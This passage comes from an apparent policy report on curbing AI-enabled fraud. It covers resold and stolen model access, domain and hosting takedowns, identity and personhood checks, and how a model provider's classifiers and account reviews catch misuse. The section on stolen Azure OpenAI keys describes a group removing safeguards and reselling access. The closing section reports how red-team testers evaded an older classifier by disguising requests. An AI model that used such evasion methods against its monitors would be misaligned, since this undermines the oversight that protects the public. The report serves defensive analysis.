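Alexander objects that open models make cloud checks partly obsolete because people can run them in too many places. Gomes, whom *Beyond Training* also cites, argues that restricting access to the models without also governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere. Alexander's objection is strongest for work that a small model does well, such as chatting with a fake shop's customers, and weaker for long, difficult intrusions, where an attacker gains more from the best hosted models. That advantage shrinks whenever someone publishes a better open model, and nobody can recall copies already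 downloaded.

### Resold and stolen access

An offender who wants a leading model but can't pass the provider's checks can buy access from someone who has passed them. Some resellers are legitimate businesses, but others break the provider's terms or sell access through stolen keys. Their buyers have included the studio with the fake dating apps and some of the attackers in the NCSC's 2026 report.

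In the best-known legal action, Microsoft sued a group in December 2024, accusing it of using stolen customer keys to get into the Azure OpenAI service, removing safeguards and selling the access to others. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure interrupted one group, but the NCSC's findings show that the trade was still going almost two years later.

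The dormant American proposal would have made cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers' checks on customers. A similar duty on model providers would give them a reason to ask who a reseller's customers were. It would cover only resellers that the provider knew about, not people selling access through stolen keys.

One weakness of unauthorised resale is that many buyers share an account. If a reseller serves 200 people through one account, a single ban cuts off all of them. But the reseller can also spread the cost of a replacement across those buyers. If a new verified account costs $1,000, charging each buyer another $5 covers it.

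## What do domain suspensions, hosting sanctions and takedowns achieve?

A scammer who runs an open-weight model on his own computer doesn't need a model provider, but his fake shops still need web addresses and servers that the public can reach. Several kinds of company can cut a shop off from its visitors, and each controls a different part of the connection.

### Who can switch off a website

When a shopper types in a shop's web address, her browser looks up the domain name to find the server and requests the page from it. The lookup depends on a registry, the single organisation that manages all names with a given ending, such as .com or .ru. Registrars sell names and enter them in the registry's database. A hosting company runs the server, and network operators connect it to the rest of the internet.

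| Company | What it can switch off | What it can see | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Any domain it manages | The customer's contact details, payments and internet address, and his other domains | Two days on average at one registrar |
| Registry | Any domain with its ending | Names, dates, registrars and the servers that names point to | Can suspend a name as quickly as a registrar, but rarely deals with the customer |
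| Hosting company | The server and everything on it | The customer's account and, if it looks, his files | Possibly sooner than a registrar, judging by research on phishing |
| Network operator | A whole hosting company's connection | Where traffic comes from and goes | Immediately once it decides, but it may need strong evidence first |

The two-day average comes from the registrar NiceNIC's own published figures (NiceNIC, 2026). In April 2026 it received complaints about 10,314 domains and suspended 8,160 of them, or 79%. Because NiceNIC advertises its response times, it is probably not among the slowest registrars.

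Suspending a domain leaves the server running, so the operator can point a new domain at it. If the host shuts down the server, the operator can point the existing domain at a copy hosted elsewhere. An agent with the right passwords could do either without the operator's help.

### How spammers changed registries and registrars

In 2007 and 2008 a .cn domain cost one yuan, about 15 US cents, which made .cn popular with spammers. On 14 December 2009 China's registry began to require paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) compared registration records with the spam that reached decoy email accounts, and found that the total amount of spam did not change. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once, but by mid-January they were registering .ru domains as fast as they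 had once registered .cn ones. They kept advertising .cn domains for about six weeks, probably because they had a stock of cheap ones to use up.

The paper's other case involved a single registrar, eNom, which was one of the largest. In September 2010 it agreed to act against illegal pharmacies identified by LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com pharmacy domains advertised in spam, and 1,223 were registered with eNom. By late January 2011 eNom had suspended 825 of these (67%), and the owners had moved another 151 to other registrars. RX-Promotion, one of the large spam programs, moved 100 of its domains to a single new registrar within three days.

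The 67% figure overstates how well the agreement worked. Including a few domains that disappeared for other reasons, 72% of the eNom pharmacies went offline early, but so did 47% of those at other registrars. Most of the suspensions also came late, on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the sample of spam ended. Earlier research on one large spam operation had found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average, so they had probably already stopped using many of these. NiceNIC's two days would be short enough to interrupt that use.

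### ICANN's duties and their enforcement

Liu and colleagues concluded that local measures would fail while other registrars were willing to sell, and that stricter rules had to come from ICANN, the organisation that accredits registrars for generic endings such as .com and .shop. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act on abuse when there is good evidence of it. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) limits "abuse" to malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site) and spam that delivers any of these. A site that copies a real retailer to collect card numbers is probably phishing, but a shop with an invented brand that charges the agreed price and sends nothing fits this definition less clearly, so a registrar may be free to leave it online.

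ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025) reports that in the first six months of enforcement, ICANN opened 192 investigations and resolved 154 of them, leading registrars to suspend over 2,700 domains. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* puts the total by April 2026 at nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. ICANN can also put a registrar out of business by ending its accreditation. The Estonian registrar Trustname.com lost its accreditation in September 2026 after four formal breach notices in three months, according to CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026). Its failures included poor responses to phishing reports.

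These totals leave out most of what registrars do. In one month, NiceNIC alone suspended about a third as many domains as ICANN's investigations reached in two years. The Dutch registry SIDN reports a more favourable figure in *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, with the share of abuse reports that led to successful action rising from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024.

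Complaining to ICANN itself rarely gets a site removed. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it closed about 14,000 abuse complaints, 97% of them as invalid, according to ICANN (2026). One unusual month accounts for 6,000 of the rejections, but the rate is still 95% without it. ICANN checks whether the complaint falls under the contract and, if so, whether the registrar did its duty, but not whether the site is phishing. In April 2026 it presented a plan, the *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), to look for breaches without waiting for complaints.

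### Domains bought by the thousand

Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, checked the 85 million domains registered under generic endings in 2025 against the lists that browsers and email services use to block dangerous sites. By mid-May 2026, those lists contained 8.5 million of them, or 10%. Rose and Aaron estimate that buyers registered 88% of the listed domains in bulk, meaning in batches of at least ten through the same registrar, with no more than ten minutes between consecutive registrations. The largest batch had 10,848 names, registered in just over five hours. Five registrars sold half of the listed domains.

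CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that the 10% includes domains that the list providers do not tie to a specific kind of abuse. That is a good reason not to treat every listed domain as criminal. The objection is weaker for the individual cases, where the pattern is clear.

One of those cases is FUNNULL, a company that supplied websites to investment scammers in South-East Asia. It appears to have registered at least 100,000 domains ending in .loan, including much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. The United States sanctioned FUNNULL on 29 May 2025, barring Americans from dealing with it. Most of its .loan domains stayed online, and it registered thousands more, some through American registrars.

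Registrars and the registry removed only about 7% of the blocklisted .loan domains within a year of registration. This can be consistent with SIDN's 94%, because SIDN counts reports and Rose and Aaron count domains. A registrar may deal with nearly every report it receives and still leave most of a batch in place if nobody reports those domains.

Registrars could close much of this gap themselves. Starting from the blocklisted .loan domains, Rose and Aaron found 31,777 others with the same registrar, hosting, timing and naming pattern. None had been suspended when they checked in September 2025. Registrars could match domains more accurately because they also have the payment details. But the criminals are regular customers who buy in volume. Rose and Aaron argue that tolerating them can make commercial sense when checks cost money and might drive away better customers.

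### Cutting off a hosting company

McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the computers that controlled six large botnets. Complaints to McColo achieved little. On 11 November 2008, the two network operators that connected it to the internet cut it off, after a *Washington Post* investigation showed them what McColo's customers were doing. The botnets' infected computers could no longer receive instructions, and by some reports worldwide spam fell to a third of its earlier level.

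Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply after the shutdown, but much of what disappeared was easy to block. Messages to addresses that didn't exist fell from as many as 900,000 a day to around 50,000. Spam from blacklisted senders also fell by more than spam as a whole. People whose provider already caught such messages would have noticed a smaller improvement than the headlines suggested.

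Martin (2009) reports in *Spam levels recover* that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent fewer messages each. The owners of six botnets had kept their controllers in one place without having to, and they had good reason not to do so again.

Still, four months is a long time compared with the domain cases. McColo had only two network operators, and they only had to stop serving that one company. They did not have to find the spammers or identify each site.

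### Sanctions on hosts that tolerate crime

"Bulletproof" hosts advertise that they ignore complaints from victims and the police. Governments have recently imposed sanctions that freeze these hosts' assets and forbid people in the sanctioning country from doing business with them.

The EU sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions and the two Moldovan brothers behind it on 20 May 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that press coverage of the plan gave the brothers about 12 days' warning. They moved much of Stark's block of internet addresses to a new Moldovan company. Another brand, THE.Hosting, appeared nine days after the sanctions on a network run by a Dutch company, according to *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* by the security company ELLIO. ELLIO tracked the move using decoy computers that record who probes them. GreyNoise's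 *Stark Industries Shell Game* found that the underlying network kept operating much as before. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes Stark itself as a front for another of the brothers' companies.

Aeza Group, a Russian host, took longer to move. The United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. On 20 July, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's addresses moving to a network operated by Hypercore, according to HEAL Security's *Bulletproof Hosting Provider Aeza Group Shifting Their Infrastructure to New Autonomous System*. In November, after Aeza had used the new network for about four months, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front company, along with another host, Media Land, The Record reports.

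In these cases the host moved and took its servers with it, so its customers may not have had to do much themselves. The network records don't show how many left, and sanctions may have frightened some away. But Stark accepted cryptocurrency, so losing access to banks may not have stopped customers from paying.

Seizing servers is harsher, because customers lose anything they have not copied elsewhere. Dutch authorities did this in the Stark case in 2026, seizing 800 servers according to *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, a blog post by NameOcean, a company in the domain business.

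### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

The best-measured takedowns are those of booters, the services that PayPal had earlier cut off. On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating, and arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. On 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and tracked what happened to the sites, their visitors and the attacks.

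Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most returned under nearly the same domain name with a different ending. The median time from buying a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two.

Visitors came back more slowly than the sites did, and the replacement sites had 80 to 90% less traffic than the old ones. The seized domains redirected to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who could therefore count visits directly. For the replacement sites, they used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. These estimates closely followed the pattern of the direct counts but were lower. Three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached the warning pages visited only one seized booter, so many customers may not have known where else to go.

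Vu and colleagues measured attacks using four sources. The first two, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoys that imitate badly configured computers. In a common booter attack, the booter sends such computers small requests in the victim's name, and they send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys record these requests. The third source was alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the fourth was the attack counts that booters display on their own websites.

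Attack numbers rise and fall for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers fitted a statistical model to two years of weekly counts to estimate how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year. They then tested whether attacks fell below that level in the weeks after each wave of seizures. They also tested Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. The last two columns below show the model's coefficients converted into percentages.

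| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% fewer | 37% fewer |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% fewer | No clear change |
| Netscout, same general type of attack | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% fewer | 18% fewer |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 13% fewer | No clear change |

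Vu and colleagues put the fall after the first wave of seizures at 20 to 40%, lasting six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect in any source. The researchers treat their figure for the first wave as an upper limit because it may include a holiday lull. Two of the four sources show a fall of about the same size at Christmas 2021. But all four fell together in 2022, which suggests that the seizures had some effect.

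The number of attacks recovered even though the returning sites did not, apparently because smaller new booters met the demand. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

In another operation in April 2026, police took down 53 domains, made four arrests and obtained databases with over three million user accounts, according to The Hacker News. They also began warning the users they had identified. These figures don't show whether attacks fell.

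### Why some effects lasted longer

Repeating the booter seizures achieved little, perhaps because nearly five months passed between the waves. An operator who needs two hours to set up a new site can earn a great deal in five months. The software company's complaints about merchant accounts worked better because the company complained again soon after a seller opened a new account.

The damage to booters' reputations lasted longer. Booters depend on subscribers who know where to find them, and the December seizures scattered those subscribers. British police also set up fake booters that collected registrations and then showed a warning, which gave customers a reason to distrust the next site they found. Users of hacking forums spoke of police competence with more respect than they had five years earlier.

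Arrests may have persuaded some owners to quit. Of the 23 booters that never returned, two openly gave up, and one operator told his channel that his income was illegal and unsustainable. But the arrests and seizures happened together, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show how many of the 23 would have closed soon anyway.

Demand for booters persisted despite these measures. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that targeted demand directly by showing warning advertisements to people who searched for booters. During the six-month campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere increased. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

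### An operator with no regular customers

Fake-shop operators have little reputation to lose when a domain is suspended. Their victims buy once and have never heard of the shop before, so operators lose few customers by moving to a new domain if they can point their advertisements at it. They may lose a place in search results or an advertising account tied to the old address, but that is much less than a booter loses when its subscribers leave.

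Agents would also shorten his time offline. In the invented scheme that earns $500 a day, the 42 hours that second-wave booters typically needed to return would cost him $875, while two hours would cost about $42. Booter owners could already rebuild a site in about two hours once they had a domain, so most of the saving would come from agents noticing the loss and starting work immediately. Faster suspensions alone can't keep up with that, and an intruder who needs a domain for one afternoon will have finished with it before a registrar responds two days later.

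But takedowns can work better against fake shops than against booters. When a booter disappears, its customers still want to knock someone offline, so they look for another. Someone shopping for a handbag isn't looking for a fraud, and if the fake shop is down when she clicks, she is likely to buy elsewhere. Even a short interruption can therefore prevent a loss, unless another of the operator's advertisements draws her in.

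An arrest would restrict him as much as anyone else. His agents might keep the shops open for a while, but somebody has to pay the bills and collect the money. Seizing his servers would disrupt the shops less if the agents kept copies with another host.

Suspending domains in batches looks more promising. Suppose he has bought 5,000 domains at $1 each. Each domain suspended individually costs him about $4.50, including missed sales. If the registrar uses his payment details to trace the whole batch and suspends it at once, he loses $5,000, as much as a new merchant account costs him in the same example. He can limit the damage by buying only what he needs each week, or by spreading his purchases across registrars and names, as FUNNULL did. A registrar would then have to recognise that several accounts with different names belong to the same person.

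## Can identity checks hold when agents open accounts at scale?

A registrar that suspends a scammer's batch of domains gains little if the scammer can buy another batch tomorrow under a new name. Banks, cloud companies and model providers have the same problem. They all rely on checks when a customer opens an account, and many of those checks depend on the process taking a person some time and trouble. Agents can fill in forms all day at very little cost, so a check slows an offender down only if it requires something his agents can't produce by themselves.

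### What each check proves

A company may want to know whether a new customer is human, who the customer is, or who the customer is acting for. A money mule, for example, can answer the first two questions honestly and still hide the answer to the third.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A person, or some capable software, solved a puzzle | Who wanted it solved |
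| Code sent by text message | The applicant could obtain a message sent to that phone number | Who holds the number, and how many other accounts use it |
| Photograph of an identity document | The applicant has an image that looks like a genuine document | Whether the document exists and belongs to the applicant |
| Live face check | A real face was in front of the camera and, if the company compares them, matches the document | Whether that person will control the account |
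| Document chip or digital credential | A government or another issuer signed the data | Whether the rightful holder is presenting it |
| Agent's digital signature | The message came from whoever holds a registered key | Who is legally responsible for the agent |

CAPTCHAs are the cheapest of these to pass. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that services which pay people to solve them charge between $1 and $4 per thousand. Thomas and colleagues found prices of $1 or $2 per thousand in 2015, so a decade of new puzzle designs has made little difference to the price. Software that can't solve a puzzle can have a person do it for less than half a cent. The solved puzzle then shows that a human took part, but that person may know nothing about the account.

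### What a fake verified account costs

Most online platforms text a code to anyone opening an account. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge track the prices for more than 500 platforms across 197 countries, using an index they introduce in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* describes how the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. A program collects the price and the number of codes in stock for each combination of country and platform. The index averages these prices, weighted by stock. It includes codes for Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, so the market extends to companies that supply agents with computing and models.

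The table shows average prices for one code in the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| By country, all platforms | Price | By platform, all countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
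| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more partly because other users can see the phone number and therefore its country. Someone who wants to pass as Japanese on these apps needs a Japanese number, whereas an Instagram account can be registered with a cheap number from anywhere.

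These prices roughly measure how strong a check is. A vendor can't keep selling codes for less than they cost to obtain, and competition limits its markup, so the price should stay close to the cost of the cheapest reliable way past the check. The invented scheme that earns $500 a day earns back the price of a 10-cent code in about 17 seconds and that of a Japanese code in 14 minutes, while a new merchant account took ten days.

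Verification codes don't always work, which raises the price of a working account. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) adds that a platform may still block an account after it passes the check. One vendor, SMSPVA, told the newspaper that it operates legally and objected to the researchers' term "gray market".

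Demand also affects prices, so a price rise doesn't prove that a platform has tightened its checks. In the 30 days before national elections, the price rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying.

Google provides clearer evidence of what a platform can do. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. Account prices fell by 30 to 40% while criminals were getting phone numbers from free internet calling services. The fall lasted until Google penalised verifications from the phone companies that criminals used most.

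### Why one number can support many accounts

Codes are cheap largely because vendors use the same SIM card for many platforms. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse what such sharing does to a check that is meant to make every account costly. If a phone number costs K, supports up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that can't be shared, then g accounts cost:

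**with separate numbers: g × (K + c)**

**with shared numbers: K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c**

Suppose a phone number costs $1, each account needs another 10 cents of work, and one number can support five accounts. Opening five accounts costs $5.50 with separate numbers but $1.50 with a shared one. A platform that assumed one number per account would overstate the offender's costs by a factor of 3.7. Maleki and colleagues calculate from published phone verification prices that this assumption overstates costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

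Raising the price of phone numbers is a poor remedy. If the price doubles to $2, an honest person with one account pays a dollar more, but the offender pays only 20 cents more per account. Limiting each number to one account raises the offender's cost per account from 30 cents to $1.10 and costs the honest person nothing, though it could inconvenience families that share a phone. A platform can apply that limit to its own accounts, but it normally can't see whether someone has used the same number on 300 other platforms.

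Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes an October 2025 police operation that led to seven arrests and targeted a network that had defrauded more than 3,000 people. According to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*, police seized 40,000 active SIM cards, and fraudsters had used the network's service to create almost 50 million accounts. That would mean about 1,250 accounts shared each card, although the network had probably used and discarded many other cards.

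Governments can restrict SIM cards. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After a Russian law banned registering accounts for other people, vendors suspended sales of Russian numbers, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A national rule can therefore make it harder to pose as a resident of that country while fake accounts remain available elsewhere.

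A new account is also worth much less than an established one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts offered for sale and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. The Instagram figure is roughly 3,000 times the price of a verification code. Many of these accounts had followers and a history, which take time to build. Restricting new accounts for their first few weeks therefore makes them more expensive to replace than a text-message check does. Agents could reduce that cost by maintaining thousands of new accounts until the restrictions end, but the offender would still have to wait.

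### Forged documents and live faces

Companies that need a customer's legal name usually ask for an identity document. Testers of these checks measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of fakes that pass, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine customers or documents that fail. (Researchers on spoofing call these APCER and BPCER.) A system can improve one rate just by being stricter or more lenient, so readers need both rates to judge it.

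The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document checkers in 2025, using identity documents from Maryland and California and fakes from its own investigators. It tested 18 systems for live faces separately. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one document checker met the department's minimum standard for both kinds of error. In the face tests, the subject of Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, four of the 18 systems met the minimum for catching fakes. These are some of the individual results:

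| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document checker 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document checker 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Face check by Paravision, which asks nothing of the user | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Face check by Idemia, which asks the user to do something | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The best face checks did much better than most of the document checkers. But the published results don't separate AI-made fakes from other kinds, so they can't show how much AI has weakened these checks.

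In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) used AI to change the text and photographs on 140 identity cards, printed the cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They then tested whether nine publicly available models could tell these images from 136 images of genuine documents. At their ordinary settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When the researchers adjusted the settings so that only 1% of fakes passed, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, so a bank using one of them at that setting would turn away most honest applicants.

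The study gives reason not to rely on a general AI model as the only document check, but it doesn't measure the checks banks use. Das and colleagues note that models trained on large private collections of documents have done much better in competitions than those trained on public data. The general models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer the strongest.

It is unclear how much forgery depends on AI. In February 2026 the operator of OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake passports and driving licences, pleaded guilty in New York. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* reports that the site had produced more than 10,000 images and sold them in packages of up to 1,000. Das and colleagues describe the images as AI-generated, but Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*,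 suspects that the site relied mostly on ordinary templates and used AI only for details such as portraits. He also tried several image generators and found that none reproduced the physical features a document expert would look for.

Vinogradov's result is reassuring about border posts, where an officer can handle the passport, but less so about companies that accept a photograph, which shows little about the paper and ink. He also judged selected examples himself and didn't measure how often a fake would pass.

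A document check that misses some fakes can still make accounts much more expensive. Das and colleagues put OnlyFake's price at about $15 per document. If 13.8% of such fakes passed, an operator would need about seven attempts for each success, costing roughly $109. That is more than 1,000 times the price of a British phone code, although the scheme that earns $500 a day would recover it in a little over five hours. This assumes that the company lets the operator keep trying and that each attempt has the same chance of success. An agent can submit the eighth application as easily as the first, so limiting repeated attempts may matter as much as the check's error rate.

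An offender who uses a real person's details has less need to forge documents. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a scheme in which North Korean computer workers were paid hundreds of thousands of dollars, much of it reported to the tax authorities under the names of Americans whose identities had been stolen. The department's *Vietnamese National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Commit Identity Theft* reports that a man who held data stolen from thousands of people admitted to conspiring to commit identity theft in a $67 million laundering scheme. A face check can expose a stolen document if the thief has to appear on camera, but the Financial Action Task Force's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* warns that criminals can use deepfakes to get around such customer checks.

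### Linking an agent to someone responsible

A company that accepts agents as customers also needs to know for whom they act. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Their proposal could work as follows:

1. The user proves her identity to a bank, a platform or another trusted organisation.
2. That organisation links her identity to the agent instance and keeps the record.
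3. The agent receives an identifier, which can also carry certified facts such as which tools it may use.
4. A website checks the identifier before dealing with the agent. It may learn only that a real person is responsible.
5. If the agent causes harm, the website asks the organisation to reveal the user's name or to act on the complaint itself.

Chan and colleagues compare this to car registration, which lets the police trace drivers without revealing their names to other motorists. As of 2026, parts of the system exist. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) list products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID that help companies identify and manage agents. But they find that current technical standards can establish only that an agent exists and had permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties every agent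 to a legal person, but acknowledge that nobody has tested the design in practice.

Signed web traffic is further along. It uses the same signatures and public keys that card networks use to recognise registered shopping agents, but any website can check them and then apply its own rules, such as letting the agent read pages but not open accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. Chan and colleagues suggest also creating "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's.

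A signature of this kind usually identifies the developer's product, not the person using it. A ticket seller that blocks the key therefore blocks all the product's users, including those who have done nothing wrong. To stop a single user, the seller has to complain to the developer, who can find the account.

An offender can also leave out the signature and let his agent pass as a person. Websites can try to make hiding an agent cost more than declaring it by requiring unsigned visitors to prove that they are human, but getting a CAPTCHA solved costs less than half a cent. Signed traffic would restrain offenders much better if websites had a stronger test of whether a visitor is human.

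### Proving that a customer is one human

A personhood credential is meant to be that test. It proves that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential from the same issuer, without revealing a name. Adler and colleagues proposed a version in 2024, which Chan and colleagues cite as a way to show that a real person stands behind an agent. It works in four steps:

1. Enrolment. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person and hasn't enrolled before.
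2. Issue. The issuer signs a credential, which she keeps on her phone with a secret key.
3. Use. When she joins a website, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but differs on every other.
4. Limits. The website allows each pseudonym one account, or a few. If it bans her, she can't return with the same credential.

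Websites can't compare pseudonyms to track a credential holder across sites, and the issuer doesn't learn which sites she joins. The credential doesn't prove that she is typing, since she could let an agent use it. That may not matter here, because the aim is to stop one operator from appearing as 10,000 people.

Somebody still has to check that people enrol only once. Maleki and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a central authority, a system generally can't prevent one person from presenting many identities. They also mention "pseudonym parties", where people collect credentials in person. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend more than one.

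Practical use is still limited. The best-known private system, World ID, scans people's irises to detect repeat enrolments and has enrolled millions of people, but in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in the country. EU countries must offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet lets its holder prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of a document. This protects privacy but doesn't by itself limit anyone to one account.

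### Rented identities, exclusion and anonymity

People can lend or sell a personhood credential, just as money mules lend their bank accounts, but requiring one could still raise an offender's costs. A thousand phone codes at 10 cents each cost $100. Paying a thousand people an assumed $20 each for their credentials would cost $20,000, and the offender would have to find a new person after every ban. The real price might be much lower where people are poor or don't expect to use the credential themselves. Having several issuers would also weaken the limit on accounts per person, because one person could hold a credential from each.

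Stricter checks also exclude honest people. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents but fail the check. At its 4.8% error rate, Idemia's face check would wrongly reject 48,000 of every million honest people who used it. A company can offer those people another route, such as an office visit or a call with staff, but offenders will try that route too. An office visit is easier to defend than a second online form because no AI agent can attend it, but it is a heavy burden on someone who lives far away or can't take time off work.

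The objection about anonymity is harder to answer. Someone who has left a violent partner or criticises a government may have good reason to open an untraceable account. Chan and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the link. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

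That reply depends on the intermediary's security and on the government it answers to. The attacker in Mexico stole 195 million identities from official systems, and such records help offenders pass checks elsewhere. Each new company that stores copies of passports adds another place to steal them from. A personhood credential avoids much of this danger if the issuer keeps no usable record, but then there may be no name to give the police.

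Different intermediaries could therefore reasonably use different checks. A discussion site mainly needs to stop one operator from posing as a crowd, so an anonymous credential would suit it better than a passport. A bank has to freeze money and answer to investigators, so it needs a name. Cloud companies and model providers are harder cases because most of their customers are harmless and use little, but a single account can support an attack on thousands of people. They could accept anonymous credentials for light use and require a verified name for heavier use. An operator could still spread work across many small accounts, but each would need a different person's credential.

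## Do chokepoints beat content-level monitoring?

A person who passes every identity check can still use an agent to commit fraud, so model providers also monitor what their customers' agents do. Chokepoints are worth the trouble they cause honest customers if they stop misuse that this monitoring misses, or stop the same misuse with fewer mistakes.

### How a model provider looks for misuse

Anthropic combines automatic classifiers with reviews of whole accounts and investigations by its staff. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Together with the company's other checks, they work roughly like this:

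1. Screening. As the model writes an answer, a cheap program reads the model's internal calculations and scores every exchange. It looks for a run of suspicious words, so a single odd word shouldn't set it off.
2. Second opinion. A more expensive classifier reads only the exchanges that look suspicious, and judges the answer together with the question. In one version, about 10% of traffic went this far.
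3. Refusal. If the second classifier also finds the exchange harmful, the customer doesn't get the answer.
4. Account review. Software and staff look for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as supposedly separate websites that share a server.
5. Investigation. Staff work out who is behind the accounts, ban them and warn other companies or the authorities.

An older system judged questions and answers separately, and testers got past it by making each look harmless on its own. Judging each question together with its answer makes this harder. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but it got 49% with one disguise and 32% with another.

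Anthropic had testers attack successive versions of its system. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system, and two in 226,000 queries to a system that read question and answer together. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be luck. They found five in 569,000 queries to the first two-stage version, compared with about 11 at the older rate, so a real improvement is more likely there. Experts using automated tools still found methods that worked across all the test questions on that version. In over 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

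### How many alarms are false

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a system that refused everything would never miss an offender. The final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, and the older one flagged 0.38%. These figures include correct flags, but they are probably close to the false-alarm rates because almost all traffic is innocent. The figures are also for weapons, which few honest customers need to ask about in detail.

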